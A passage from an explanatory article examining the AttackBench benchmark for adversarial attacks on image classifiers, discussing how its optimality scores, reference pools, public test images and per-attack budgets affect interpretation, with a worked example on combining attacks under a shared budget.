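- ART's version of JSMA, an older sparse attack, has no untargeted mode.
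- FMN in Foolbox crashes under ℓ0 during the projection.

The published tables also list a local optimality of 66.2% for the batched TorchAttacks version of Auto-PGD under ℓ2 on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, although the benchmark's formula gives zero. The attack made a single forward pass, so the 5.2% of images on which it "succeeded" can only be ones that the network already misclassified. Low and middling scores are therefore hard to interpret without the success rate and the number of passes.

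### The reference is only the best known result

An optimality of 98% means that an attack came close to the best perturbations in the pool, which may all be larger than necessary. This matters most when the pool is small. The ℓ0 pool contains only six implementations of five attacks and omits Brendel–Bethge, which came second to σ-zero in the σ-zero paper's own comparison. An attack that beats the others on almost every image is compared almost entirely with its own results, so σ-zero's 99.8% on ImageNet mainly shows that the other four attacks rarely did better. On the gradient-masked network, every gradient attack in the pool may find perturbations far larger than the true minimum.

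Adding a stronger attack lowers the scores of the others. The benchmark can recalculate those scores from stored distances without rerunning the old attacks. In August 2025, the AttackBench website listed 20 attacks and 102 implementations, the same numbers as in the paper.

The benchmark tests only untargeted attacks on image classifiers. Because its networks and test images are public, someone could tune an attack to them or store the answers in the attack's code. Cinà and colleagues suggest a hidden test set as a safeguard.

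### One budget for several attacks

No attack reached a global optimality of 100%, so combining attacks can still give tighter results. But AttackBench gives each attack its own 2,000 passes, so running seven attacks takes 14,000. Scionis and colleagues (2026) instead fix one total for the whole ensemble and study how to divide it among the attacks.

The best combination need not consist of the attacks with the best individual results. Suppose three attacks find these distances on four images:

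| Attack | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| B | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.875 |

A and B have the lowest means, but adding B to A leaves the mean of the smallest distances at 2.5. Adding C instead lowers it to 1.625. A ranking like AttackBench's would place B above C.

FMN came within three points of first place under ℓ1 on AttackBench's CIFAR-10 networks, but it received only a small share of the passes in the ℓ1 ensemble of Scionis and colleagues. The results are compatible because the two studies used different networks, and APGD_min, which received most of the ensemble's passes, was not in AttackBench's pool.
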